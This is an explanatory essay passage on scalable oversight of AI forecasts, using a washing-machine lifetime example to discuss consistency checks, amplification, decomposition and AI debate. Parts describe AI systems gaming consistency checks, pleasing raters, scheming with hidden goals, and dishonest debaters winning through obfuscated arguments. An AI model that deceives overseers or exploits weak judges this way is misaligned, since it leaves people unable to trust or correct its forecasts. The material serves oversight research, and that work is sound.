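The rule in the first row links five-year survival, ten-year survival and the conditional chance. If this result carries over to washing machines, the overseer would learn more from checking that rule than from checking whether S(10) exceeds S(5), which falls under the last row before the total. Comparing the forecasts for an event and its opposite was little use on the news questions, where forecasters with larger contradictions were, if anything, more accurate.

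Some of the correlation arises because better models do better at everything. Error rates on MMLU, a general exam for language models, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier scores, not far below the totals of 0.62 and 0.49. The totals were higher, at 0.85 and 0.66, for a second measure, which compares a system's answers with those of a forecaster that runs one model of the world many times and counts how often each event happens. Because the researchers tested few forecasters and calculated correlations for ten rules on two sets of questions, some of the highest correlations are probably partly luck.

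Even with a perfect correlation, the manufacturer could only rank forecasters. That might help it choose between two systems, but it wouldn't show whether 12 years is right for this machine. These questions also resolved within months.

To test longer-range predictions, Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks based on 900 questions that resolve by 2028. Researchers can measure a system's contradictions on these questions now and its accuracy once the answers are known.

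### Newer models

Models have improved but still contradict themselves. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a web search tool and 1,587 ForecastBench questions published between May and July 2026. Another model wrote related questions for each one. When GPT-5.1 separately estimated the chances of an event and its opposite, the root-mean-square gap between their sum and 100% was 22 percentage points. For sets of three or more outcomes of which exactly one must happen, the gap was 47 points.

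Valid checks also get harder to write as the rules get more complex. A model that reviewed the related questions rejected 1 of 1,581 opposites and 35 of 404 sets of outcomes (nearly 9%).

Training a system to predict outcomes can reduce some contradictions and increase others. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained a small language model on about 52,000 questions from news articles, rewarding it for accuracy and calibration. They then ran the 2028 checks. Violations of the rule for "A and B" fell by 75% on the arbitrage measure, but violations involving an event and its opposite rose by 46%. The overall improvement was 15% on that measure and 4% on the other. The main text reports 44% and 19%, which don't match the paper's own results table.

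### How a system changes its mind

A system's predictions can also contradict one another over time. Suppose it gives a 50% chance that the washing machine will last 12 years. Next month it will receive the first failure records, and it gives a 70% chance that they will be good. It would raise its estimate to 60% if they are good and lower it to 40% if they aren't. The average of its new estimates, weighted by these chances, is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54%. Since its own predictions imply that the records will raise its estimate on average, it should have given 54% in the first place.

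A forecaster that follows Bayes' rule never expects its own estimate to rise or fall on average. Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use it to test how language models reason, by fitting the formula

change in estimate = β₀ + β₁ × starting estimate.

The score is β₁, which should be zero. A positive score means that high estimates tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, which strengthens the system's initial leaning.

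They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasts, contested opinions and whether a conference should accept a paper. Another language model read the reasoning and estimated the tested model's belief at each stage. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and instructions. On forecasts it averaged 0.037, which means the gap between an estimate of 80% and one of 20% would widen by about 2 points with each step of reasoning.

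In forecasting, scores further from zero were associated with worse Brier scores, but the researchers couldn't show the same link for conference papers. They tested only the models' own reasoning, not their response to outside evidence. A system that never changes its predictions would also get a perfect score of zero, so the measure can't show whether a system learns from the failure records.

Other work suggests this problem shrinks as models improve. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compares models from five families and finds that the larger and more capable ones follow Bayes' rule more closely when they receive evidence. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) tests whether a model's beliefs drift as it produces a series of answers based only on its own earlier ones.

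### Consistent predictions that are all wrong

Suppose a manufacturer has a system whose survival curves are exactly right, and somebody changes it so that every predicted lifetime is halved. The chance of lasting five years becomes the old chance of lasting ten, and in general the new curve is

S′(t) = S(2t).

The median for the washing machine falls from 12 years to 6, which is badly wrong, but the predictions still agree with one another:

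| Question | Correct system | Halved system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of lasting five years | 89% | 62% |
| Chance of lasting ten years | 62% | 15% |
| Chance of reaching ten, given five | 70% | 24% |
| Chance of failing within five years | 11% | 38% |

A system that halves every lifetime can still make predictions that agree with one another. It rates ten-year survival as less likely than five-year survival. The predicted 62% chance of surviving five years, multiplied by the 24% chance of then surviving another five, gives the predicted 15% chance of surviving ten. The probabilities of failure within five years and survival beyond five add up to 100%, so a trader can't make a guaranteed profit by betting against them. Rewording the questions won't reveal the error either, because the system makes the same error each time.

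The construction passes because these checks test only whether all the answers could be true together. The halved curve could be correct for another washing machine, but not for this one. Doubling every lifetime would also pass. So could Christiano's instrumental policy, if its answers all fit one coherent story that raters liked.

Paleka and colleagues point out that a system that answers 50% to everything passes several of their checks, including the one for opposites. It fails the check on ten-year survival, because 50% times 50% is 25%, not 50%. They expect that passing many different checks would be hard without a consistent model of the world. That is probably true, and it may be why contradictions and Brier scores are related. But a consistent model can still contain a false assumption about bearings, and every prediction that depends on that assumption will be wrong in the same direction.

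An overseer could detect the halved system's error by watching how it revises its predictions, but only with evidence from real machines. The system predicts about 74 failures per 1,000 machines in the first two years, and only about 19 occur. If it learns from this, it will raise its estimate for this design and then for the next one, and the overseer will notice that its revisions always go the same way. (He and colleagues' score could miss this, because it measures the slope β₁ and a uniform rise would appear in β₀.) If a seal begins to harden only in year eight, the early records will not show this kind of gap between predicted and actual failures.

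### Training a system to be consistent

Developers could penalise contradictions during training, or correct them afterwards. Whether this improves accuracy depends on how they do it.

The simplest correction replaces a system's probabilities with the nearest ones that are consistent with one another. It changes the earlier answers of 30% for failure and 80% for survival to 25% and 75%. If the machine fails, the sum of the two Brier scores falls from 0.49 + 0.64 = 1.13 to 1.125. If it survives, the sum falls from 0.13 to 0.125. The correction therefore improves the total score whatever happens, and the same is true for any set of opposites, nested events or mutually exclusive outcomes. But the gain is small, and individual forecasts can get worse. If 30% was right and only the 80% was wrong, the correction moves the failure forecast away from the right value.

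Earlier attempts to make AI predictions more consistent had little success. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong violations between a question and its opposite fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those between different wordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that generates related questions, finds the trader's best corrections and adopts them. It became more consistent on the rules used for the corrections, but it didn't reliably improve on other rules or make more accurate forecasts.

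Yuan and colleagues report a much better result. They trained a small language model to read GPT-5.1's answers to a group of related questions, along with the reasoning behind each, and produce new probabilities. The training combined the Brier score on resolved questions with penalties for contradictions and for moving far from the original answers. They compared this model with versions trained without one of these components and with simpler methods.

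| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| No penalty for contradictions | −9.7% | −52% |
| No access to the original reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 answers | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest consistent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make its answers consistent | +4.0% | −100% |

Here, a contradiction means that the probabilities for opposites or for a set of outcomes don't add up correctly. The full method made forecasts more accurate and more consistent. But removing the penalty for contradictions left accuracy about the same, so the penalty doesn't seem to have caused the improvement in accuracy. Most of that improvement depended on the original reasoning. The method also worked almost as well (−8.9%) when the model read ten separate answers to the same question instead of answers to related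 questions. Extra evidence and training on real outcomes probably explain most of the improvement.

The two methods that removed every contradiction barely improved accuracy or reduced it. GPT-5.1 could easily find consistent numbers, but they were less accurate than its original ones.

For the washing machine, nobody has outcomes to train on, so training can use only the penalty for contradictions and the penalty for moving away from the original answers. Suppose the system gives a median of 8 years when asked how soon half the machines will fail, and 12 when asked how long half will last. The overseer can see from the contradiction that she shouldn't rely on either number. After training, the system might answer 12 both times without having learned anything about the bearing. If the true median is 8 years, both answers are now wrong, and she no longer has the contradiction, which was her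 only warning.

Comparing the reasoning behind the two answers would be more useful. If the reasoning for 8 years mentions a thin seal and the reasoning for 12 years doesn't, an engineer can inspect the seal.

Paleka and colleagues warn that a system could learn to satisfy consistency checks without becoming more accurate, and they suggest having an adversary generate new checks that the system is likely to fail. The manufacturer could also save the system's answers before correcting them and keep some kinds of check out of training, as it could with measurements of wear.

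## Breaking a prediction into parts people can judge

Decomposition splits a question into smaller ones that people can answer and then combines the answers. For example, an overseer with no opinion about a whole washing machine may work with one engineer who has watched motors wear out for years and another who has tested hundreds of bearings. Decomposition lets the overseer use what these engineers know about the parts.

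Suppose the engineers give the motor a 90% chance of lasting ten years, the bearing 80% and the control board 83%. The machine works only while all three do. If the parts fail independently, its chance of lasting ten years is

0.90 × 0.80 × 0.83 = 0.60.

Under the survival curve with a 12-year median, which assumes that wear builds up, that chance is 62%. The overseer has a second estimate, close to the system's, based on judgements that people are qualified to make.

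### Small errors and a forgotten seal

Small changes to the parts can destroy this agreement. The table converts each result into a median life, assuming wear builds up as before.

| Judgements | Chance of lasting ten years | Median life |
|---|---|---|
| The three original parts | 60% | 11.6 years |
| Each part 5 points lower | 50% | 10.0 years |
| The three original parts and a door seal at 70% | 42% | 8.9 years |

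Few engineers could tell whether a bearing's chance is 80% or 75%, but if all three estimates are 5 points too high, the machine's chance is 10 points too high. Errors in different directions partly cancel, so three unrelated errors of about 5 points typically move the result by about 6. Splitting the machine into more parts doesn't necessarily help. With ten parts, lowering each part's chance from 95% to 90% lowers the machine's chance from 60% to 35%.

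The seal is a worse problem, because the answer can be wrong even if all three original judgements are exactly right. Forgetting a part always makes the result too high, since each extra chance the engineers multiply in is at most 1. They could add an entry for "everything else", based on old repair records, but a new design may fail in ways that old machines didn't.

The multiplication also assumes that the parts fail independently. Suppose half the buyers wash every day, and their motors, bearings and boards have ten-year chances of 82%, 65% and 72%. For the other buyers, the chances are 98%, 95% and 94%. The averages are still 90%, 80% and 83%, but the share of machines that last ten years is now 63%, because the same machines tend to lose several parts. The three original judgements are compatible with anything from 53%, if no machine loses more than one part, to 80%, if motors and boards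 fail only in machines whose bearings also fail. The engineers could avoid the assumption by estimating the chance that the bearing lasts given that the motor has lasted, but someone who has only tested bearings will find that harder to judge.

### Iterated amplification

Three parts are few enough for people to handle alone, but a careful forecast might need thousands of small judgements. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed training a model to do most of this work. They list long-term prediction among the tasks that are too hard for a person to demonstrate or grade. Their method, iterated amplification, involves a person, H, and a model, X, that answers questions:

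1. H takes a question, puts a series of subquestions to copies of X, and combines their answers into an answer of H's own.
2. A second model learns to imitate H's decisions about what to ask and how to combine the answers, so that H doesn't have to take part every time.
3. This imitator and the copies of X answer a large number of questions together.
4. X learns to produce those final answers directly, without asking any subquestions.

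The steps run in parallel and repeat. At first X answers at random, so H can answer only questions that need no help, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X for the simple parts of slightly harder questions, and X learns to answer those questions too. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the method as repeatedly training a model M to imitate Amp(M), which is a person answering with access to M. It also discusses a version in which Amp(M) inspects M during training.

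H might ask X how long the washing machine's bearing will last. X would have learned to answer such questions in an earlier round, from H's work on loads, lubricants and water leaks. If everything goes well, X eventually gives roughly the answer that an enormous team of people like H would have reached.

Christiano and colleagues use the example of choosing between two designs for a public transport system, where evidence about long-term results takes ten years to arrive. A person could ask which design is more useful, which costs less and what might go wrong with each. The question about cost then leads to smaller ones, such as what comparable projects cost and how this one differs. The split doesn't have to be efficient. The person and several copies of the model only need to do somewhat better together than one copy alone, because the model can then learn from the better answers.

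Researchers tested amplification on five toy problems. In one, a rule moves each of 64 items to a new position, and the model has to say where an item will be after up to 63 moves. The position after 32 moves is the position after 16 moves followed by 16 more, so the question can be split in two. Models trained by amplification learned all five tasks almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. They needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

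But hand-written code played H, so no person took part, and the researchers say their results don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks. The simplest questions, such as where an item goes in a single move, also received guaranteed correct answers, which nobody can supply for a new bearing. Accuracy fell slightly with each level of splitting, because an answer at one level depends on several answers at the level below. This loss could grow quickly with less reliable answers. If each simple answer is right 99% of the time and a question depends on 64 of them, all of them will be right only 53% of the time.

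### Knowledge that doesn't come apart

Amplification depends on the assumption that people can keep splitting a hard question until they reach questions they can judge. Research on factored cognition examines whether many people or models, each working on a small piece of a problem, can solve the whole. Christiano and colleagues think the assumption is likely to hold for complex tasks, and point out that organisations often achieve much more than any of their members could alone. Copies of a model should also be easier to coordinate than employees, since they have no office politics or conflicting interests.

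But some knowledge is more like intuition. Suppose a system has learned from ten million service records that machines with a certain combination of drum weight, spin speed and door shape tend to fail around year nine. No single record shows this pattern, and nobody can read all ten million. Copies of the system could split up the records, count the failures and add up the results, but only if somebody already knew which combination to look for. If H asks why the answer is nine years, the system may have no better explanation than its success with similar machines.

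The team of H and its helpers could then predict 12 years from parts they understand, while a system trained directly on the records predicts nine and is right. Christiano took this objection seriously. In his 2020 argument about inaccessible information, he expected amplification to run eventually into knowledge that it never produces, although he still considered it the best concrete strategy available at the time. (A later section describes a proposal to learn background assumptions from data and write them down for people to judge.)

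### Approving the reasoning instead of the result

Amplification trains a model on answers that people and models build step by step. Process supervision similarly rewards the steps in the model's own reasoning that lead to a prediction, rather than the outcome. A rater might check whether the system used the right test for the bearing, allowed for eight washes a week and multiplied the chances correctly.

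Checking the reasoning suits the washing machine example because an engineer can check its steps in an afternoon, whereas the outcome takes years. It also avoids much of the luck in individual outcomes. A system rewarded only for outcomes can learn any method that works, including one people would reject if they saw it.

Raters can still approve a step because it sounds right, just as they can with a finished answer. Long arguments make this worse because they may contain a flaw that no one can find. The next section covers arguments with such hidden flaws, called obfuscated arguments.

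Another objection is that the steps people approve may not be the ones that produced the prediction. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained by amplification may solve a task in a completely different way from the person who split it up. They consider this flexibility important because working through separate pieces can be very inefficient. But it also means the system may no longer use the method the overseer approved.

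She can test for this by telling the system to assume a 60% chance for the bearing instead of 80%. Its figure for the whole machine should then fall from 60% to 45%. If the figure barely changes, the system probably got the original one some other way. She could also have an ordinary program multiply the chances. She would then know how the total was calculated, but not how the system arrived at 80% for the bearing.

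Asking the system in advance what its prediction will depend on is less reliable. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) ran forecasts about 30 times for each of 15 Metaculus questions and nine times for each of 59 basketball games. A language model compared pairs of runs and listed "cruxes", the factual questions on which the two runs disagreed and which could have changed the conclusion. They also asked a model to predict the cruxes without seeing the runs.

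Before one game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the model suggested that free throws might be decisive. Its forecasts actually differed on other points, including whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. The model had read all the scouting reports behind the forecasts, so it didn't lack the information. For Metaculus, it saw only the questions, while the forecasts drew on web searches, which may explain some of the mismatch there.

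Reber and colleagues grouped differently worded versions of the same crux and measured how many groups appeared on both the list of predicted cruxes and the list of real ones. The overlap was smaller than when they shuffled the cruxes between the lists at random. Shuffling makes the two lists resemble each other, so this result shows that the predicted cruxes differed from the real ones, but not that the model did worse than guessing. Reading one finished forecast helped, but still left many cruxes unidentified. Nine runs of a basketball forecast typically produced 28 distinct cruxes, and the number was still rising.

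The manufacturer therefore shouldn't rely on a list of parts the system writes before making its forecast. Comparing several runs would give a better list, but it wouldn't reveal the door seal if every run left it out, because a crux has to be something on which the runs differ.

### Does splitting a question improve the answer?

Psychologists tested decomposition on people long before anyone tried it on language models. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, found signs that judgments may be more accurate when people supply the parts and a computer combines them than when people do both in their heads. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, reanalysed two earlier studies of problems in which people multiply their estimates together. Decomposition helped with the nine problems whose answers were extreme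 and uncertain, but not with the other six.

Someone guessing how many loads of washing a country does in a year could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, but can probably guess the number of households and the loads each does in a week much more accurately. Breaking the question into parts would probably improve an estimate of a washing machine's lifetime less, because a guess of 8 or 16 years is already much closer than a factor of 100.

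Merely asking AI forecasters to split a question seems to help little. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using 100 ForecastBench questions that resolved in December 2024. The table compares three kinds of decomposition with a plain request for a forecast. A Fermi estimate combines several rough guesses about parts of a problem.

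| Prompt | Change in Brier score (negative is better) | Average distance of forecasts from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | (baseline) | 13 points |
| Split by time | −0.008 | 16 points |
| Split by event | +0.007 | 17 points |
| Fermi estimate | +0.008 | 17 points |

None of the three changes in accuracy was statistically significant. But the forecasts became bolder, and an overseer who saw a neat breakdown leading to a bolder number might well trust it more. A prompt to use Bayesian reasoning made the forecasts even bolder and clearly less accurate, raising the Brier score by 0.030. These are old models, and newer ones may be better at combining their own estimates.

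A more recent test gave the forecaster new research on each subquestion. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) took 500 questions about events in late 2025, such as whether a regulator would approve a drug by the end of the year. An AI agent wrote three to five subquestions for each. GPT-5 researched these and forecast the answers, and Gemini 3 Pro then answered the main question using this material and the original research.

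The Brier score improved from 0.141 without the subquestions to 0.132 with them. This result is borderline, although the researchers call it significant. When they repeatedly resampled the questions, the version with subquestions did better in 94.4% of the samples. That version also had an unfair advantage, because the research on the subquestions took place two days after the main research. Two days may matter little for most questions, but the improvement wasn't large, so the delay could explain part of it.

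Bosse and colleagues also separate each score into calibration and what they call refinement, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. The subquestions reduced the calibration error from 0.026 to 0.008, but refinement got slightly worse, falling from 0.091 to 0.083. So the whole improvement came from better calibration. The models generally gave "yes" too high a probability, and a simple correction for that might have worked about as well as the subquestions.

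The version with subquestions also received more research, so the test doesn't show that the splitting itself helped. The same extra research on the original question might have improved the score just as much. Together with the earlier null result, this suggests that decomposition is most useful when it prompts someone to find new information. For example, splitting a prediction of a washing machine's lifespan into predictions for its parts is more useful if an engineer then tests the bearing.

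No person judged the parts in either test of AI forecasters. Gemini 3 Pro also didn't use a fixed rule to combine the subforecasts into its answer, so an overseer who had checked every subforecast would still have had to trust how the model combined them.

### Parts that still need judgement

Some questions remain hard to judge even after people split them into parts. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine this problem in AI safety research in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They consider a plan in which AI agents help estimate the probability that the next, more capable system is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. Developers can't safely deploy the system and wait to see whether it causes serious harm to find out, so they have to rely on indirect evidence.

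The researchers call weighing that evidence a fuzzy task, meaning one without clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus even if they can't define a bus exactly. In other fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically flawed, and splitting the task may only produce smaller tasks of the same kind. One of their examples is judging how relevant an experiment on one AI model is to whether another model is scheming. A washing-machine engineer faces a similar question when she judges how much a bearing test at 112 loads a week shows about a family's machine that does eight.

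Bowkis and colleagues still think decomposition is useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole. They consider it an open question how often this is true in safety research. It seems true of the washing machine's bearing, which engineers can test separately, but less so of an entry for "everything else".

They also worry that the parts may all be wrong for the same reason. They imagine ten research papers that each give evidence that the next system isn't scheming. If each paper independently had a 10% chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten were misleading would be one in ten billion. But if they all relied on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that theory had a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten were misleading would be at least 10%.

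Estimates for a machine's parts can share an error even if the parts fail independently. Suppose each engineer's estimate has a 20% chance of being 5 points too high. If the errors are unrelated, all three estimates will be too high in 1 case out of 125, and the machine's real chance of lasting ten years will then be 50% instead of 60%. If all three engineers assumed the same number of washes a week and that number is too low, all three estimates will be too high in 1 case out of 5. This can happen even if every engineer is careful, and checking each estimate against the same assumption won't reveal the error.

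Bowkis and colleagues expect more shared errors when AI systems do the research, because copies of a model have the same training and weights. Human reviewers also share biases, and researchers share methods. Some of these connections are hard to find, since a group of results can depend on one another even when no two appear related. Existing oversight methods, including amplification and debate, have no good way to combine uncertain answers that are connected in these ways.

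One remedy they mention is to draw a Bayesian belief network, a map of which pieces of evidence depend on which. Another is to base the assessment on a few key studies, but then people have to trust whoever chose them, possibly an AI agent. More simply, the manufacturer could ask each engineer for separate estimates at eight and at twelve washes a week. It could then multiply the chances within each case and average the results, weighted by how common each kind of household is. This works only for assumptions that somebody has noticed.

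### Experts who can only rule answers out

So far the engineers have had to give a number for each part. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* uses complementary labels, which are easier to give because they only rule out an answer. A cardiologist, for example, may not know what disease a patient has but may be sure that it isn't heart disease.

Every question must have a fixed list of K possible answers, with one specialist responsible for each answer. The researchers choose a specialist at random and ask whether the correct answer is the one that specialist is responsible for. A yes identifies the correct answer, while a no rules out one answer. Because the choice was random, each wrong answer was equally likely to be the one ruled out.

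Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions with four options each and gets 300 wrong. If specialists rule out one wrong option per question, they will rule out the system's choice in about a third of those 300 cases, or 100. They never rule out its choice when it is right. The system therefore picks a ruled-out option 10% of the time. The researchers can work backwards from that rate, r, with the formula

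accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × r,

which gives 1 − 3 × 0.10 = 70%, without anyone knowing the correct answers.

Each rejection contains less information than a correct answer, so the method needs n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) rejections to match the precision of n correct answers, where K is the number of options and A is the system's accuracy. With four options and an accuracy of 70%, about 386 rejections give the same precision as 100 correct answers.

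On a set of medical exam questions, the method estimated a model's accuracy at 92.7%, averaged over three samples of 300 rejections, the same as its score on the full set of correct answers. On a set of difficult maths problems, the estimate for another model was 48.4% and the full score was 44.2%. Estimates were much less stable for a small set of Japanese financial reports with 16 possible industries, where the standard deviation was about 16 points. The researchers also used rejections to guide an automatic search for better ways to organise AI agents, and the resulting systems beat several designs made by hand.

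These results confirm the statistics, but no specialists took part. The researchers generated the rejections from answers they already knew, so every rejection was correct. They acknowledge that real experts can be biased or unsure and can have overlapping fields.

The method could help with some questions about washing machines, such as which part of a new design will fail first. An electronics engineer may be able to rule out the control board even if she knows nothing about bearings. With enough such questions about different designs, the manufacturer could estimate how often the system identifies the right part, but that average wouldn't show whether the system is right about this machine.

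The method fails if the experts can't tell whether an option is wrong. Suppose they reject whatever option they receive, including the correct one. The rejected option is then a random choice from all four, and any system will pick it 25% of the time. The formula then gives an accuracy of 1 − 3 × 0.25 = 25%, whether the system is perfect or useless. With three options, such as a median life of 8, 12 or 16 years for the new machine, every system would appear right about a third of the time.

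## Debate between AI systems before a weaker judge

People who split a prediction into parts can leave one out, and so can an AI system that lists the parts for them. Debate gives a second AI system a reason to look for what the first one left out. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly.

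In the basic version, two systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Training adjusts both systems to win this zero-sum game more often. After training, developers can skip the debate and use the opening answer.

### Twelve years or six

Suppose debater A answers that the new washing machine's median life is 12 years, and debater B answers 6. B argues that the drum bearing will fail first, after about 2,500 washes, which a family doing eight washes a week reaches in six years. A replies that the bearings in the manufacturer's laboratory test were still in good condition after 2,500 washes. B replies that they had worn past the limit of 0.5 mm. A says the wear was only 0.2 mm and names the page of the test record. The judge knows nothing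 about bearings, but now she only has to look up one number, and A wins if the record gives 0.2 mm.

B could have attacked the motor or the seal instead. The judge never hears those arguments, because a debate follows a single line of argument and a debater that abandons its line loses. She accepts 12 years because B was trying to win, chose the bearing as the weakest point in A's argument, and failed. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. Which first move is best depends on an enormous number of possible games, but one game between two strong players is evidence about it, and a beginner can count the final score.

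Debate has an advantage over amplification because B has a reason to find the right subquestion, so nobody else has to think of it. But B has to be about as capable as A, because if B knows nothing about seals, the judge won't hear about the seal.

Both systems can give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood, and either can argue that nobody knows. If A answers "between 7 and 17 years", B can win only by producing evidence for a narrower range. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a justified admission of ignorance, but not so readily that systems plead ignorance every time. Developers would notice if systems did that, but they might not notice if a system confidently answered "12 years" and its opponent couldn't convince the judge that the evidence was too weak.

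### Why a lie should lose

The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A liar has to keep every new statement consistent with the facts and with its earlier statements, while its opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players see a photograph of a cat and the judge doesn't. Each player can reveal one pixel to settle a dispute. The honest player says that a small green patch is the cat's eye. The liar claims that the photograph shows a dog and that the patch is grass, but then has to explain why there is no green just above or below it. In informal games, Irving and colleagues found lying extremely difficult as long as the players knew how to play.

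"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment with handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels, which two players took turns revealing. One player supported the correct digit and the other supported a wrong one.

| | Six pixels | Four pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's accuracy with random pixels | 59.4% | 48.2% |
| Honest player wins, if the liar can change its digit | 74.4% | 59.7% |
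| Honest player wins, if the liar names its digit first | 88.9% | 85.2% |

Requiring the lying debater to commit to a digit in advance clearly helped the judge. However, neither debater could fake a pixel, so the equivalent debate about a washing machine is one over a test record that neither system can alter.

The paper also has a mathematical version of the argument. It replaces the human judge with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. On its own, the judge can answer the questions in the class P. If a system can show it some evidence x, the judge can also settle whether there is any x that it would accept, which gives the class NP. If an opponent can then reply with y, the question becomes whether

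there is an x such that, for every y, H(question, x, y) = 1.

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, debate with perfect play can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit.

A weak judge can settle a dispute about a long simulation by checking a single step. Suppose AI system A claims to have simulated 5,000 washes, about 12 years of use, and found a washing machine's bearing intact at the end, and system B disagrees. A states the bearing's condition after 2,500 washes, and B says which half contains the error. A then states the condition at the middle of that half, and they keep halving the disputed part in this way. After 13 rounds they disagree about only one wash, which the judge checks.

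### What the argument needs from the judge

The theorem's assumptions favor debate. It allows a different judge program for each problem, and it assumes that the program never makes a mistake and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. A human judge may have belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether she already believes its conclusion. If she is sure that all modern appliances break after six years, the test record may not change her mind. Irving and colleagues think that debate works above some level of judging ability, but they call it an open question whether people reach that level. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asks whether the truth still has an advantage when statements are hard to check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

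Chance causes another difficulty, which matters a lot for lifetimes. Suppose every wash has a 1 in 7,200 chance of breaking the machine, which gives a median life of about 5,000 washes. A dishonest debater could present a simulated machine that breaks at wash 100. Only about 1.4% of machines would break by then, but the judge can't fault any step in the simulation because a machine can break in any wash. Irving and colleagues found no natural protocol for this case.

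Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published a protocol called doubly-efficient debate in 2024. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes it in detail. Debater A states the probability of each next step instead of its result. Each debater then supplies a random number between 0 and 1, and the protocol adds the two and drops the whole-number part, so that 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If either number is random, the combined number is too, so neither debater can choose when the machine breaks. Debater B can challenge any probability that A states, and the judge settles the challenge by sampling that step many times. A laboratory could do this with bearings that have completed 2,500 washes, but not with door seals of a new rubber that have spent eight years in people's homes, because no such seals exist yet.

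### Errors that neither side can find

So far B has been able to find the flaw in A's argument. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano described a case in which it can't, called the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains it with prime numbers. A standard test quickly shows that the product of two enormous primes isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the product is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and says that none of them contains a factor. Its opponent can tell that this is false but not which range to challenge. If it picks the wrong one, the dishonest debater splits that range into ten more, and the debate eventually ends at a number that isn't a factor. The judge sees that this last claim is correct and rewards the dishonest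 debater.

The same problem could arise in the washing machine debate. Suppose A supports its forecast of 12 years with ten subclaims, each of which rests on ten more, and each of those on another ten. One of the 1,000 claims at the bottom is wrong, and A doesn't know which. B has learned from millions of service records that such machines fail early, but can't say why. If B challenges one of the 1,000 claims at random, it finds the error in one debate out of 1,000 on average, and training rewards A in the other 999. The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because a correct forecast may also depend on 1,000 claims. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscated arguments also arose in practice, without prompting, in Barnes's earlier experiments.

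### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate lets the opponent express doubt without having to find the error. One system, the prover, makes the argument, and its opponent, the estimator, only assigns probabilities.

1. The prover states an answer, for example that the median life is at least 12 years. The estimator gives a probability that this is true, say 30%.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too low, too high or about right, and lists a few subclaims that together settle the answer.
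3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. The protocol randomly marks each subclaim true or false according to those probabilities, and works out whether the answer would then be true (1) or false (0). If the prover said that 30% was too low, it earns that result minus 0.30. If it said too high, it earns 0.30 minus the result. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.
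5. The prover chooses one subclaim to examine further, and the estimator's probability for it takes the place of the 30% in the next round.
6. In the last round, the human judge's verdict replaces the random result.

The prover also gets a small reward at the start if its answer matches a random draw from the estimator's first probability. The stakes then rise every round, so an honest prover that loses early can recover those losses once the estimator contradicts itself or the judge.

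Suppose the prover claims that 30% is too low and gives three subclaims, about the motor, the bearing and the seal, all of which must be true. If the estimator gives each an independent 90% chance, its estimates imply a 73% chance that all three are true, which contradicts its earlier estimate of 30%. The prover then gains 0.43 on average, before any adjustment for the stakes. An estimator that gave each subclaim a 67% chance would be consistent, because the three chances multiply to 30%. The prover would then have to choose a subclaim it can show to be true.

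Suppose a dishonest prover lists ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither it nor the estimator knows which. The estimator can defeat the argument without finding the error by giving each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and a 0% chance that all ten are true. If the prover picks a subclaim at random, says that 90% is too low, and lets the judge decide, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, so on average it gains nothing.

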